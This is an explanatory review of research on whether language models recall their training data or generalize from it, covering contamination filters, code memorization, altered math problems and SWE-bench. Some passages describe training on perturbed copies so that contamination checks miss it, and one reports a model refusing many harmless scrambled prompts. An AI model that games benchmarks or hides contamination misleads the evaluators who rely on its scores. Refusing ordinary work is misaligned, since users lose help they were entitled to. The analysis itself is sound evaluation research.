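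When researchers deleted only exact copies of the 50 tokens, the new model still completed about 40% of the sequences word for word. When they deleted every passage that shared five or more consecutive tokens with any of the sequences, the new model completed about 1% of them.

The surviving sequences have two main explanations. After the weakest deletion, most examples look like templates and frequently copied text, such as a genealogy site's standard surname page or a common definition of dyslexia. One comes from a mathematics puzzle about removing ten unit cubes from a 3 by 3 by 3 cube without changing its surface area, and the new model wrote the condition about surface area. Liu and colleagues searched the data for neighbors of a few randomly chosen survivors and found near-duplicates for every one, which an exact filter had missed because they differed by a word or a punctuation mark.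 After the strongest deletion, the survivors were mostly patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. Models trained on entirely different data could also complete a larger share of these than of the earlier survivors, which suggests that models reconstruct them rather than recall them. Liu and colleagues found no case of what they call creative generalization, though their largest model was small and the test used only 25-token completions.

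Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 and found that it completed 74.4% of the sequences without having seen them verbatim. The two rates are hard to compare because the model, the data and the amount of training differ, but both show that deleting exact copies is a poor way to produce a model that has not seen the text.

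Stricter deletion also removes unrelated text. The five-token filter removed about 31% of all the training data, since many passages happen to share five tokens with one of the 150,000 listed sequences. The new model then differs from the old one in much more than the sequences under study, and it may do worse on them simply because it has learned less. Even this filter would miss the kind of equivalent that Spiesberger and colleagues found for every MBPP problem, where two functions do the same job with hardly any text in common. Developers who try to filter dangerous knowledge out of training data face the same difficulty.

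Someone who wanted to cheat could exploit the gap by training a model on altered copies of a text. Liu and colleagues took recent texts that their models could not have seen and made 2,000 altered copies of each, for example by replacing tokens with random ones at least every few positions, so that no copy shared a long run of tokens with the original. After brief training on copies with half the tokens replaced, even a model with half a billion parameters completed one of the texts verbatim. The usual check for contamination, a search for shared runs of words, would not have flagged the training data.

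### Code that does the same thing in different words

A model can also reproduce what a function does without reproducing its text. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna et al., 2026) calls a training function *counterfactually functionally memorized* if the tested model's version behaves like the original but has substantially different text, and a reference model's version does not behave like the original.

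The researchers started with code in five programming languages, all of it code that four open models had trained on late in their development. They used a small language model to select functions with "meaningful logic" that an owner would want to keep confidential, such as pricing rules or a company's internal thresholds. Only 7 to 10% of functions passed, and the researchers kept 5,000 for each dataset, or fewer for Rust and Go. Each model then wrote the rest of the function, given its name, its parameters and up to 250 tokens of the preceding code, but no description of what it should do.

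A coding agent then ran the results to compare them. Real functions rarely run on their own, so the agent supplied missing libraries and built stand-ins for databases and web services. It designed ten inputs from the original function alone, ran the original and both models' versions on each, and recorded everything observable, including return values, errors, files written and changes to stored objects. The functional similarity of two versions is the share of inputs on which all of these match. A comparison counted only if the original ran on at least eight inputs and gave at least two different results, and the inputs exercised at least 80% of its lines. About 90% of the functions met these requirements.

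Meeus and colleagues treat two versions as equivalent if their functional similarity is at least 0.8, and treat the text as different if its BLEU score, which measures the overlap in runs of one to four tokens, is below 0.75. For reference models they used earlier *checkpoints*, copies of a model that developers saved partway through training. With OLMo-3, for instance, the reference is the model at the end of its main training, and the tested model is the same one after a further stage that included the selected functions.

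| Tested model | Functions that met all three conditions |
|---|---|
| OLMo-3, 32 billion parameters | 1.0–3.4%, depending on the dataset |
| OLMo-3, 7 billion parameters | 0.7–2.8% |
| StarCoder and CrystalCoder | 0.3–0.5% |

In one example, the original function hard-codes values for particular cities. The larger OLMo-3 wrote code with a completely different structure (a BLEU score of 0.26) that gave the same results on 80% of the inputs, while the earlier checkpoint's code matched on none. For the larger OLMo-3, comparing texts would have missed 92% of the functions that the agents flagged.

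The study also shows how much comparison with a reference model can change a count of memorized text. In CraneCode, a set of Python functions, the larger OLMo-3 wrote near-verbatim copies of 1.6% of the originals. The earlier checkpoint, which had not been through the training stage that included them, did so for 1.2%. Functions that only the later model copied made up 0.5% of the set. A standard extraction test, which uses no reference model, would have counted the full 1.6% as memorized, about three times as much.

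Those figures also give a rough estimate of the noise. If the later model copied 1.6% and was alone in copying 0.5%, both models copied about 1.1%, so the earlier model must have been alone in copying about 0.1%. Training on a function shouldn't make a model worse at reproducing it, so those cases are probably due to chance differences in how the models phrased their answers. Chance could also explain about as many of the cases where only the later model copied, which would reduce the 0.5% to around 0.4%. The rounding makes this imprecise, but the same correction is worth applying to the functional results.

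The agents take two to five minutes per function. Meeus and colleagues found that the best faster substitute is a language model that only reads both versions. The best such model caught 68% of the equivalent pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Since only about 2% of the pairs were equivalent, roughly four in ten of its flags would be wrong. It is therefore more suitable for choosing which functions to run than for estimating a rate.

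### Is an earlier checkpoint a fair comparison?

An earlier checkpoint has not trained on the functions in question, but it has also had less training in programming. If the later model writes a correct function and the earlier one fails, either difference could be the reason. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that some of what they detect may be improved generalization.

This worry is realistic because a small amount of relevant training can noticeably improve a skill. In another experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 0.09% of a model's training data with artificial grade-school mathematics problems. The resulting model did much better than the ordinary OLMo-2 on new problems of the same kind, and slightly better even on problems that needed more steps than any it had trained on. Someone who compared the two models only on the training problems could have mistaken the whole improvement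 for recall.

Selecting functions with hard-coded logic answers the objection well when the logic is arbitrary. A model can't use programming skill to work out which number a company assigned to which city. In another example, a function that requests translations from the Chinese company Baidu draws a random number between 32,768 and 65,536. The later model used the same range, while the earlier checkpoint used 1 to 1,000,000. A better programmer would have no reason to prefer the original range, so the match is good evidence of recall, although the model may have remembered it from another program that uses the same service.

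But a selected function isn't necessarily arbitrary, since confidential logic can be easy to guess from a descriptive name and the surrounding code. The small model that selected the functions also made mistakes. It was told to reject programming-contest solutions, yet one of the published examples simulates dust spreading over a grid around an air cleaner, which looks very much like a contest puzzle. The headline rates cover all the selected functions, so they combine recall and improved skill in unknown proportions. Separate results for functions with high-surprisal constants and rules would be more informative.

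The comparison can also undercount recall. Some of the functions had already appeared in OLMo-3's main training, and CraneCode consists of rewritten code whose originals may have appeared there too. The earlier checkpoint may therefore have recalled a function itself, and the comparison would then exclude that function even if the later model also recalled it.

Trivial functions can also meet the similarity thresholds. If the original function returns "false" on eight of the ten inputs, a version that always returns "false" would reach a similarity of 0.8 without containing any of the logic. The agents had instructions to look for trivial matches like this, but it would pass under the numerical rules alone. Each model also wrote only one version, choosing the most likely token at every step. A reference model that would write an equivalent function in 40% of random attempts could easily fail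 on that one. Comparing success rates over many attempts would be closer to the definition of Zhang and colleagues, which uses averages.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, offer a way to correct for the later model's greater skill. They borrow a method from economics called *difference-in-differences*, which also uses checkpoints from a single training run but adds a comparison group of texts that the model never trained on:

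$$\hat\tau = \big(\bar Y^{\text{trained}}_{\text{after}} - \bar Y^{\text{trained}}_{\text{before}}\big) - \big(\bar Y^{\text{untrained}}_{\text{after}} - \bar Y^{\text{untrained}}_{\text{before}}\big)$$

Suppose a model's success rate on functions in its training data rises from 2.0% to 4.5% between two checkpoints, while its success rate on similar functions left out of that data rises from 2.2% to 3.5%. The 1.3-point gain on the left-out functions comes from the model improving at programming in general. Subtracting it from the 2.5-point gain on the training functions leaves 1.2 points that come from having trained on those particular functions.

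The two groups can start at different levels, but they must be on *parallel trends*, meaning that without training on either group, performance on both would have improved by the same amount. This could easily fail for code. Meeus and colleagues found that the Python functions OLMo-3 reproduced in behavior but not in text had an average of 83 other functions with similar meaning in the training data, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. A model trained on 83 similar functions would get better at a function even if that function itself were missing from the data. The comparison group would need equally many similar functions in the training data, or the method would count learning from similar functions as recall.

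The method also gives only the average for a group. Lesci and colleagues used it on the Pythia models and found that memorization was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, but they could not say whether a model had memorized any particular passage. An average may be enough for a benchmark score, but it is not much help in deciding whether a model recalled one impressive proof.

Developers who plan ahead can do better by planting test items themselves, choosing at random which ones go into the training data so that the planted and unplanted items are comparable. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten such experiments in a single training run, altering 1.8% of the data in total, and found little interference between them. In the contamination experiment, the model scored about one percentage point higher on benchmark questions planted with their answers four times each, and 19 points higher on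 those planted 144 times. The model had forgotten much of what it saw early in training. It had 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models generally retain more, but the results show that contamination can make almost no difference to a score.

### Tracing answers to the training data

Researchers can also start from an answer and look for the training documents that contributed to it. Zhang and colleagues reused their 400 models to do this. They compared models that had trained on a given document with models that hadn't, measuring each group's accuracy on a text from outside the training data. In the pairs with the strongest influence, the document and the text were nearly identical. In one pair, the supposedly unseen text was the same news report as the training document, taken from the same web address except that it began with "http" instead of "https".

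For larger models, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, instead paired phrases from questions with related phrases from the answers and counted how often each pair occurred in the same training document. They defined *distributional memorization* as the rank correlation between these counts and the probabilities that a model gave to the answer phrases. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) used a version of the measure based on the longest matching run of text.

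With the Pythia models, the correlation was strongest for trivia questions, at more than 0.35 for three-word phrases, and it grew with model size. It was weaker for a broad test of academic knowledge and not statistically significant for translation or grade-school mathematics, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that models generalize on these last two tasks. A separate estimate of the effect, based on how similarly training documents and test questions would change the model during training, was also largest for trivia and smallest for translation.

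The trivia result is convincing, but the mathematics result is weak evidence about competence, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems and so produced hardly any successful reasoning to explain. The measure is also poorly suited to detecting recall of a single solution. A model that has memorized a proof from one document will assign high probability to phrases that are rare in the training data. This lowers the correlation, so the measure would count the proof as generalization.

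Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied questions that their models could actually answer. They used *influence functions*, which estimate without retraining how a model's output would change if a document had slightly more or less weight in training:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(x) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(x, \theta)$$

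The last factor, the gradient of the loss on document $x$, describes how training on the document would change the model's parameters $\theta$. The matrix $H$ describes how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the parameters in each direction. The first factor describes how much a change in the parameters would affect $f$, a measure of how well the model predicts the answer. For models with billions of parameters, $H$ is far too large to compute, so the researchers approximated it.

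Researchers took two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The mathematics was simple, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line through two points. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, they contained the answer only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger, although answers to many of the individual steps appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents.

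The influential documents for mathematics mostly showed how to do the calculation. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included code or formulas for finding a slope. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that had different numbers. Documents that helped with one factual question usually didn't help with other factual questions. Questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no calculation mostly did not show the pattern seen for mathematics, so similar wording is unlikely to explain it.

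This is the best direct evidence here that a model can apply a method learned from its training data instead of recalling a stored answer, but it has two weaknesses. First, the 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data, so a decisive document could have been missing. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the pattern across different numbers supports them. Second, duplicates can hide a document's influence. If "3 × 7 = 21" appears in a million documents, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so none will rank as influential even if the model has stored the answer. Zhang and colleagues saw this with templated news stories, where the influence was divided among many copies. Duplication may explain why no document containing the answer ranked as influential for the simplest sums, but it cannot explain why the same pages of code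 helped with slopes the model had to calculate from different numbers.

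## Does a lower score on an altered mathematics problem show recall?

People without access to the training data can also look for recall by changing the numbers in a question, as in the slope problems. They change a published problem so that a remembered answer helps less or not at all, then compare the model's scores on the two versions. Researchers do this with code repositories and chart questions too, but the reasoning is easiest to see in mathematics, where the answer is often a single number.

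### What each alteration leaves intact

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a question from MATH-500, a popular set of 500 competition-style problems: for how many positive integers $n > 1$ is $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power? The condition holds exactly when $n$ divides 24, and 24 has seven divisors greater than 1, so the answer is 7. The table gives an invented example of each main kind of alteration to this problem.

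| What changes | Altered question | Correct answer | Does the remembered answer still work? | Does the remembered method still work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names or wording | Count the whole numbers $k$ above 1 for which $2^{24}$ is a $k$th power | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Numbers | The same question about $2^{36}$ | 8 | No | Yes |
| A condition | For how many $n > 1$ does some perfect $n$th power greater than 1 divide $2^{24}$? | 23 | No | No |
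| Layout | The original with its words in reverse order | 7 | Yes, after decoding | Yes, after decoding |

A model can't solve the version with new numbers by reciting a stored answer, but it can still apply a stored method, and reliably counting the divisors of any exponent is already a useful skill. The changed condition tests whether the model detects that the method no longer fits. New wording or layout doesn't change the answer, so a model that recognizes the problem can still recite the answer, and a lower score on those versions mostly measures how well the model reads.

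Problems can be altered in many other ways. *GSM-Plus-BN* (Paul, Karim and colleagues, 2026), a Bengali version of an earlier English test, lists eight types of alteration. One adds a sentence that is on topic but useless, which leaves the original answer correct. Another removes a fact that the solution needs, so any numerical answer is wrong and the correct response is that the problem can't be solved.

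Wrong answers can be more informative than the score, because all wrong answers are scored the same. Suppose we change both the number and the condition, and ask for how many values of $n > 1$ the number $2^{36}$ is divisible by some perfect $n$th power greater than 1. The correct answer is 35. A model that recites the stored answer will write 7, one that applies the stored method will write 8, and one that makes a slip could write anything.

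### What the gap contains

Even when an alteration makes a stored answer useless, the score can fall for other reasons:

$$S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{altered}} = R + D + \varepsilon$$

Here $R$ is the number of points that recall added on the original problems and can't add on the altered ones, $D$ is the number lost because the altered problems are harder, and $\varepsilon$ is chance. $D$ is difficult to judge by eye. Changing 12 × 5 to 17 × 8 keeps the reasoning the same but makes the arithmetic harder. If the new numbers are rounder than the old ones, $D$ is negative.

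We can estimate $D$ by applying the same kind of alteration to *fresh problems*, meaning problems first published after the developers had collected the model's training data. Suppose a model gets these scores:

| | Original | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old problems | 90 | 78 | 12 |
| Fresh problems | 70 | 66 | 4 |

The model can't have stored the fresh problems, so its 4-point drop on them comes from difficulty and chance. Subtracting this from the 12-point drop on the old problems leaves 8 points attributable to familiarity with them. This is the difference-in-differences method that Lesci and colleagues used on checkpoints, except that it measures the effect of altering the problems instead of the effect of further training.

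The subtraction assumes that the alteration adds equal difficulty to both sets. In this example the fresh problems are harder for the model even after alteration (66 against 78), and a change that lowers the score by 4 points on hard problems may lower it by more or less on easier ones. The estimate also depends on the scale. If the alteration multiplies the odds of success by the same factor in both sets, instead of removing the same number of points, the model would have scored 81 on the old problems without familiarity, and the estimate becomes 9 points. The assumption is safest when the two sets match in subject and difficulty, and when the same people alter both without knowing which problems are old.

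The estimate also combines the chance errors of four scores. If the scores are treated as independent, its standard error is about 6 points with 200 problems in each set, so the 8 points could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 problems in each set, the standard error is about 2.6 points.

### Grade-school arithmetic in 2024

Much of the early evidence concerns GSM8k, a set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a new set of 1,205 problems of the same kind, written by people without help from language models. They compared models' scores on the two sets, so $D$ here is any difference in difficulty between them.

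The researchers tried hard to make GSM1k as difficult as GSM8k. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and wrote a new one with a set number of steps, and the researchers then dropped problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k. Nineteen people who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Fourteen people working against the clock solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8k, did about equally well on both sets. That check comes closest to a difference in differences, but both models are so weak at arithmetic that it could hardly have revealed a difference in difficulty.

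The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8k. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models showed almost no gap. Models with large gaps still had some skill. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower on the new problems but solved more than half of them.

To see whether recall caused the gaps, the researchers computed the probability that each model gave to the GSM8k test problems, assuming that models give higher probability to text they were trained on. Models with higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36 (the abstract gives the same number as a squared correlation). Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but gave the problems a fairly low probability. Zhang, Da and colleagues suspect that its training leaked information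 about the correct reasoning even if it didn't include the problems. They add that developers may gather training data that resemble a benchmark, or release whichever checkpoint scores best on it. Either practice could raise the score on old problems without the model memorizing any answers, so "familiarity" in the calculation above covers more than recall.

Generating new problems from templates is cheaper than commissioning them. In early 2024, Srivastava and colleagues rewrote problems from MATH, the larger set behind MATH-500, as functions that generate a version with different numbers each time, so that no version needs to be reused. Their results suggested substantial contamination, even in leading models. The GSM1k paper objects that such functions can generate only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

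Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made templates from 100 GSM8k problems and generated 50 versions of each, making 50 test sets of 100 problems. For 21 of the 25 models they tested, the score on the original problems was in the upper part of the range of scores on the new sets. The drop in score from the original problems to the new sets was larger for models such as Gemma2-9B and Phi-3, and negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B.

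Scores fell more when the researchers changed the numbers than when they changed only the names. We would expect this if the models had stored answers, because a stored answer is still correct when only the names change. Harder arithmetic could also lower scores, but the researchers kept the new numbers close to the original ranges and found that the models' arithmetic remained accurate there.

The count of 21 out of 25 is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the models were tested on the same 100 original problems. If those problems happen to have slightly easier numbers than the average version, nearly every model will score higher on them even without recall.

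Mirzadeh and colleagues put more weight on the spread of scores. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini around 15 points higher, although every set requires the same reasoning. They suggest that models replicate reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning. The spread can't support so strong a conclusion. A model with a 90% chance of solving each problem has a standard error of 3 points on a set of 100, and its best and worst scores on 50 such sets will typically differ by 13 or 14 points. Occasional mistakes, whatever their cause, are therefore enough to explain the spread.

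### Smaller gaps in later models

By 2026, even a small model could score nearly as well on the altered problems as on the originals. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems and their originals. When it reasoned step by step, the model scored 97.9% on the originals and 96.6% on the altered versions, a drop of 1.3 points.

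To judge such a small gap we need a *paired comparison*, which matches each original problem with its altered version. Haiku got both right or both wrong in 977 pairs, solved only the original in 18, and solved only the altered version in 5. If the alteration made no difference, those last 23 pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 5 would occur by chance about 1% of the time. If we treat the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of problems, that probability rises to 7 or 8%, because differences in difficulty between problems then count as noise. Even with pairing, when Haiku solves only one of the two problems in 2.3% of pairs, as it did here, it takes about 900 pairs for a one-point gap to reach two standard errors.

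The 1% is too optimistic, however, because GSM-Symbolic has only 100 templates. Each original appears about ten times among the 1,000 pairs, so a difficulty with one template can count several times. Mirzadeh and colleagues had also already put the altered problems online, and the gap would shrink if Haiku had trained on them.

Kutakh also had Haiku write Python programs and let a computer do the arithmetic. The drop should then have disappeared if harder sums were the cause, but it was 1.7 points. Ambiguous wording may be part of the cause. In one template, Allan buys 60 more cannoli "and 40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", which could refer to the cannoli he just bought or to all he now has. The programs were almost always right on the original but wrong on 9 of the 11 altered versions. A model that has seen the original with its solution may know which reading the answer key uses.

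On harder problems, the size of the drop depends heavily on the model. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, and disguised the text in 13 ways, such as spelling every word backwards or writing it in a zigzag across several rows. They kept the numbers and the answers, and told the models how to undo any change that needed decoding. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while Nemotron-7B, a small open model, lost 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to process many of the scrambled prompts.

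Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning is overfit to standard formatting. That may be right, but the results provide little evidence for or against recall. A model can still recite the old answer once it has unscrambled the text, and if it can't unscramble the text, it will fail however good it is at mathematics. On the AIME 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The researchers also marked an answer wrong if it reached 32,000 tokens, so some models may have run out of tokens while unscrambling the text.

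Scores can also drop when models have had no chance to memorize the questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 new questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

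The questions were new, so recall of leaked answers can't explain the difference, but a small rate of random error can. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time, and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. Errors in reading images accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The researchers had also kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once, which made further failures more likely. On a published benchmark, readers might have blamed the same drop on recall.

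### Why a small gap does not prove a clean training set

Suppose a model has stored the answers to a share $m$ of a benchmark and can solve a share $c$ of the problems without them, and suppose that storage and skill are independent. If the altered problems are equally hard, the model scores $c$ on them. On the originals it also gets the stored problems that it couldn't have solved, so

$$\text{gap} = \big[c + m(1-c)\big] - c = m(1-c)$$

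A model that has stored half the answers will score 20 points lower on the altered problems if it can solve 60% of them, but only 1 point lower if it can solve 98%. The drop measures how much the stored answers raised the original score, which is little when the model can solve nearly all the problems.

For Haiku, the formula gives $m = 1.3/3.4$, or about 38%. For Phi-2, which has a much larger gap of 6 points on GSM1k, it gives 12 to 15% if we take "more than half" to mean 50 to 60%. Neither figure is a serious estimate, since the formula attributes the whole gap to recall and Haiku's gap is itself uncertain. But the model with the smaller gap could easily have stored more.

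The formula also fits a pattern in the GSM1k results, where the leading models had no gap. These models might have been able to solve new problems regardless of what they had seen, or their developers might have kept GSM8k out of the training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues favor the first explanation, which matches the formula because a higher $c$ is enough to shrink the gap when $m$ stays the same. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and they think it unlikely that the company took special care with the data only for its largest model. They also point to the Llemma models, which show almost no gap even though their public training data contain a few GSM8k problems.

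Altered problems that are slightly easier than the originals can also hide a small benefit from recall. The Claude models scored slightly higher on GSM1k than on GSM8k, which suggests that the new problems are a little easier. If the altered problems are neither easier nor in the training data, a zero gap shows that stored answers made little difference to the score.

### When a familiar problem misleads a capable solver

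A model that fails on an altered problem may lack the skill, in which case it may have solved the original by recall. Or it may have the skill but not use it because the altered problem looks like one it knows. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, make a similar distinction between plainly poor performance and performance that looks adequate but is unstable. They report that models often stick to learned patterns when the context has changed.

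This ambiguity is greatest when an alteration calls for a new method. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) alters the most difficult MATH problems in two ways. The original method still works after the simple alteration but not after the hard one. A model that applies a remembered shortcut therefore solves the original and the simple version but fails on the hard version. Comparing the two altered versions is useful because reciting the old answer doesn't work on either, so the difference in scores between them is largely due to the remembered method. But the hard versions are also more difficult to solve, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) likewise notes that they are more complex. $D$ is therefore large by design, and a model that had never seen MATH would also do worse on them.

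Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, asked models whether the Pythagorean theorem applied to a triangle with a given angle, and varied the angle. The models leaned towards "yes" in some cases where the angle was not 90 degrees. The words "right angle" in the question strongly affected the models, even when those words contradicted the stated angle. The researchers call applying a theorem without checking its conditions *premise oversight*.

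After training on worked solutions, Llama 3.2 3B's score on GSM1k fell from 56.3% to 39.0%. When Peng and colleagues instead trained it on explicit statements of theorems and their conditions, it scored 57.2%. The models tested were small, and larger ones may check conditions more reliably.

An irrelevant statement can also mislead a solver. In one problem from Mirzadeh and colleagues, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Adding statements like this lowered scores by up to 65%, and showing the models eight worked versions of the same question without the irrelevant statement generally didn't help. The researchers infer that models convert statements into operations without understanding them. But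 school problems seldom include irrelevant numbers, and a student who had learned to expect every number to matter might well subtract the five too.

To tell whether a model lacks the new method or was misled by a resemblance, experimenters can give it another problem that needs the method but doesn't resemble a well-known one. A model that solves this problem but fails on the look-alike has the skill. Experimenters can also warn the model that the look-alike differs from the published version and see whether its score recovers. Both kinds of failure matter to users, but a model without the method will fail wherever the method is needed, while a misled model will fail mainly on problems close to ones it knows.

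### Completing the question instead of answering it

Altered problems measure recall indirectly, through the drop in score from the original problems. Wu and colleagues looked for recall directly by cutting off test questions partway and checking whether models could write the rest word for word. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question about $2^{24}$ and then solved it, while Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question. The table shows how often two models completed a question exactly after seeing the first 60% of it.

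| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83 competition problems) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

The missing part of a question is a better test of recall than the answer, because the model can't deduce the missing part from what it has been shown. Nothing in the opening words indicates that the missing number is $2^{24}$, so an exact match is strong evidence that the model has seen the question. Answers are also often small whole numbers, which a weak solver may guess by luck, and Llama got one AIME 2025 problem right through faulty reasoning.

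The comparison still needs a reference model, because a model may complete some questions without recalling them. When shown 80% of each question, Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500 and 10% of AIME 2025, presumably because the last few words of a question are often a stock phrase. A test set's age is also not a reliable sign that a model can recall it. MinervaMath dates from 2022, well before Qwen2.5, yet Qwen could complete hardly any of it.

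Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, about the same share as it could complete. But it may have recalled the rest of those questions and then worked out the answers.

Wu and colleagues tried to show that stored answers also mattered. Earlier work had found that Qwen's MATH-500 score improves after training with random rewards, which don't depend on whether an answer is correct. They reproduced this result, then repeated the training on randomly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these problems, only correct rewards led to steady improvement. They concluded that random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorized answers to MATH-500.

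The reasoning is again a difference in differences, with training in place of alteration, but the two problem sets are not well matched. Long sums with many decimal places are quite unlike MATH problems, and the model so rarely got them exactly right that the researchers had to give partial credit. They also found that a large part of the gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the answer format. Fresh competition problems would have made a fairer comparison. The completion rates are stronger evidence than the training experiment.

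A model's failure to complete a partial question is weak evidence against recall. The model may have seen a paraphrase or a translation, and a model trained as an assistant may comment on the partial question instead of continuing it.

### Fresh competition problems

Mathematics competitions produce new problems every year, so researchers can test models on problems that haven't yet entered any training data. *MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions held in 2025. The results showed substantial progress in mathematics and confirmed that contamination had affected earlier benchmarks. A high score on a new competition is better evidence of competence than a high score on MATH-500, because the model can't have memorized the new competition's answers.

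One competition is a small test, though. The version of AIME 2025 that Wu and colleagues used has 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 percentage points. Even with all 162 MathArena problems, a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 4 points. A model's scores on an old and a new competition may also differ because one was harder, and human contestants' scores could help check this.

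A new problem can also resemble an old one. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training data contained differently worded equivalents of published programming exercises, and the same could easily be true of competition problems. Human contestants prepare by working through past papers, and we usually call the result skill. The resemblance matters more if someone claims that a model can handle a kind of problem that was not in its training data.

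Problems also stop being fresh. The AIME 2025 problems were already available for download when Golikov and colleagues used them to test GPT-5.4 in 2026. GSM1k's creators kept its problems private at first but promised to publish them by June 2025, and by 2026 Peng and colleagues were using GSM1k as an ordinary test set. Whether a problem is fresh therefore depends on when the model's developers stopped collecting data.

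## How much of the success on coding tests comes from remembered repositories and fixes?

Using new problems matters even more in programming, because the standard test consists entirely of problems that people had already solved in public. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, including Django, a toolkit for building websites. Each task starts from an *issue*, a bug report or request filed on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's files (the *repository*) as they stood before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue.

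Two sets of hidden tests decide whether the change is correct. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. The second passes on the old code and must keep passing, to check that the change broke nothing else. The developers' own change, the *gold patch*, is the reference solution, but a model's patch can look quite different and still pass. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, reports in its guide *SWE-bench Verified* that 93 software developers screened the tasks, with three people checking each one. In a separate review, Epoch AI found that most of the tasks would take an engineer less than an hour.

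Fixes this small can often be worked out from the issue. *Agentless* (2024) sorted the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the original benchmark, and found that around half the issues specify which file to edit. Some contain the exact code of the fix. Other parts of a fix are arbitrary, like the name `get_annotation`. If the hidden tests depend on them, a model that remembers the gold patch can pass, while an excellent programmer who hasn't seen the patch can fail.

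### Tests that demand an unstated name

In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests require details that the issue doesn't specify, as with `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, they check behavior that the issue doesn't mention. One task comes from a patch that dealt with three issues in a mathematics library. The tests cover all three, but the model is given a description of only one.

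Recall raises scores on tasks like these. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed, so a solver that handled every issue correctly but never guessed an unstated requirement would score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. If the engineers judged the tasks correctly, a score well above 84% would suggest recall or very good guessing.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a parameter of that name, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", referring to versions of Django. The repository the model was given predated the parameter, so the name almost certainly came from training.

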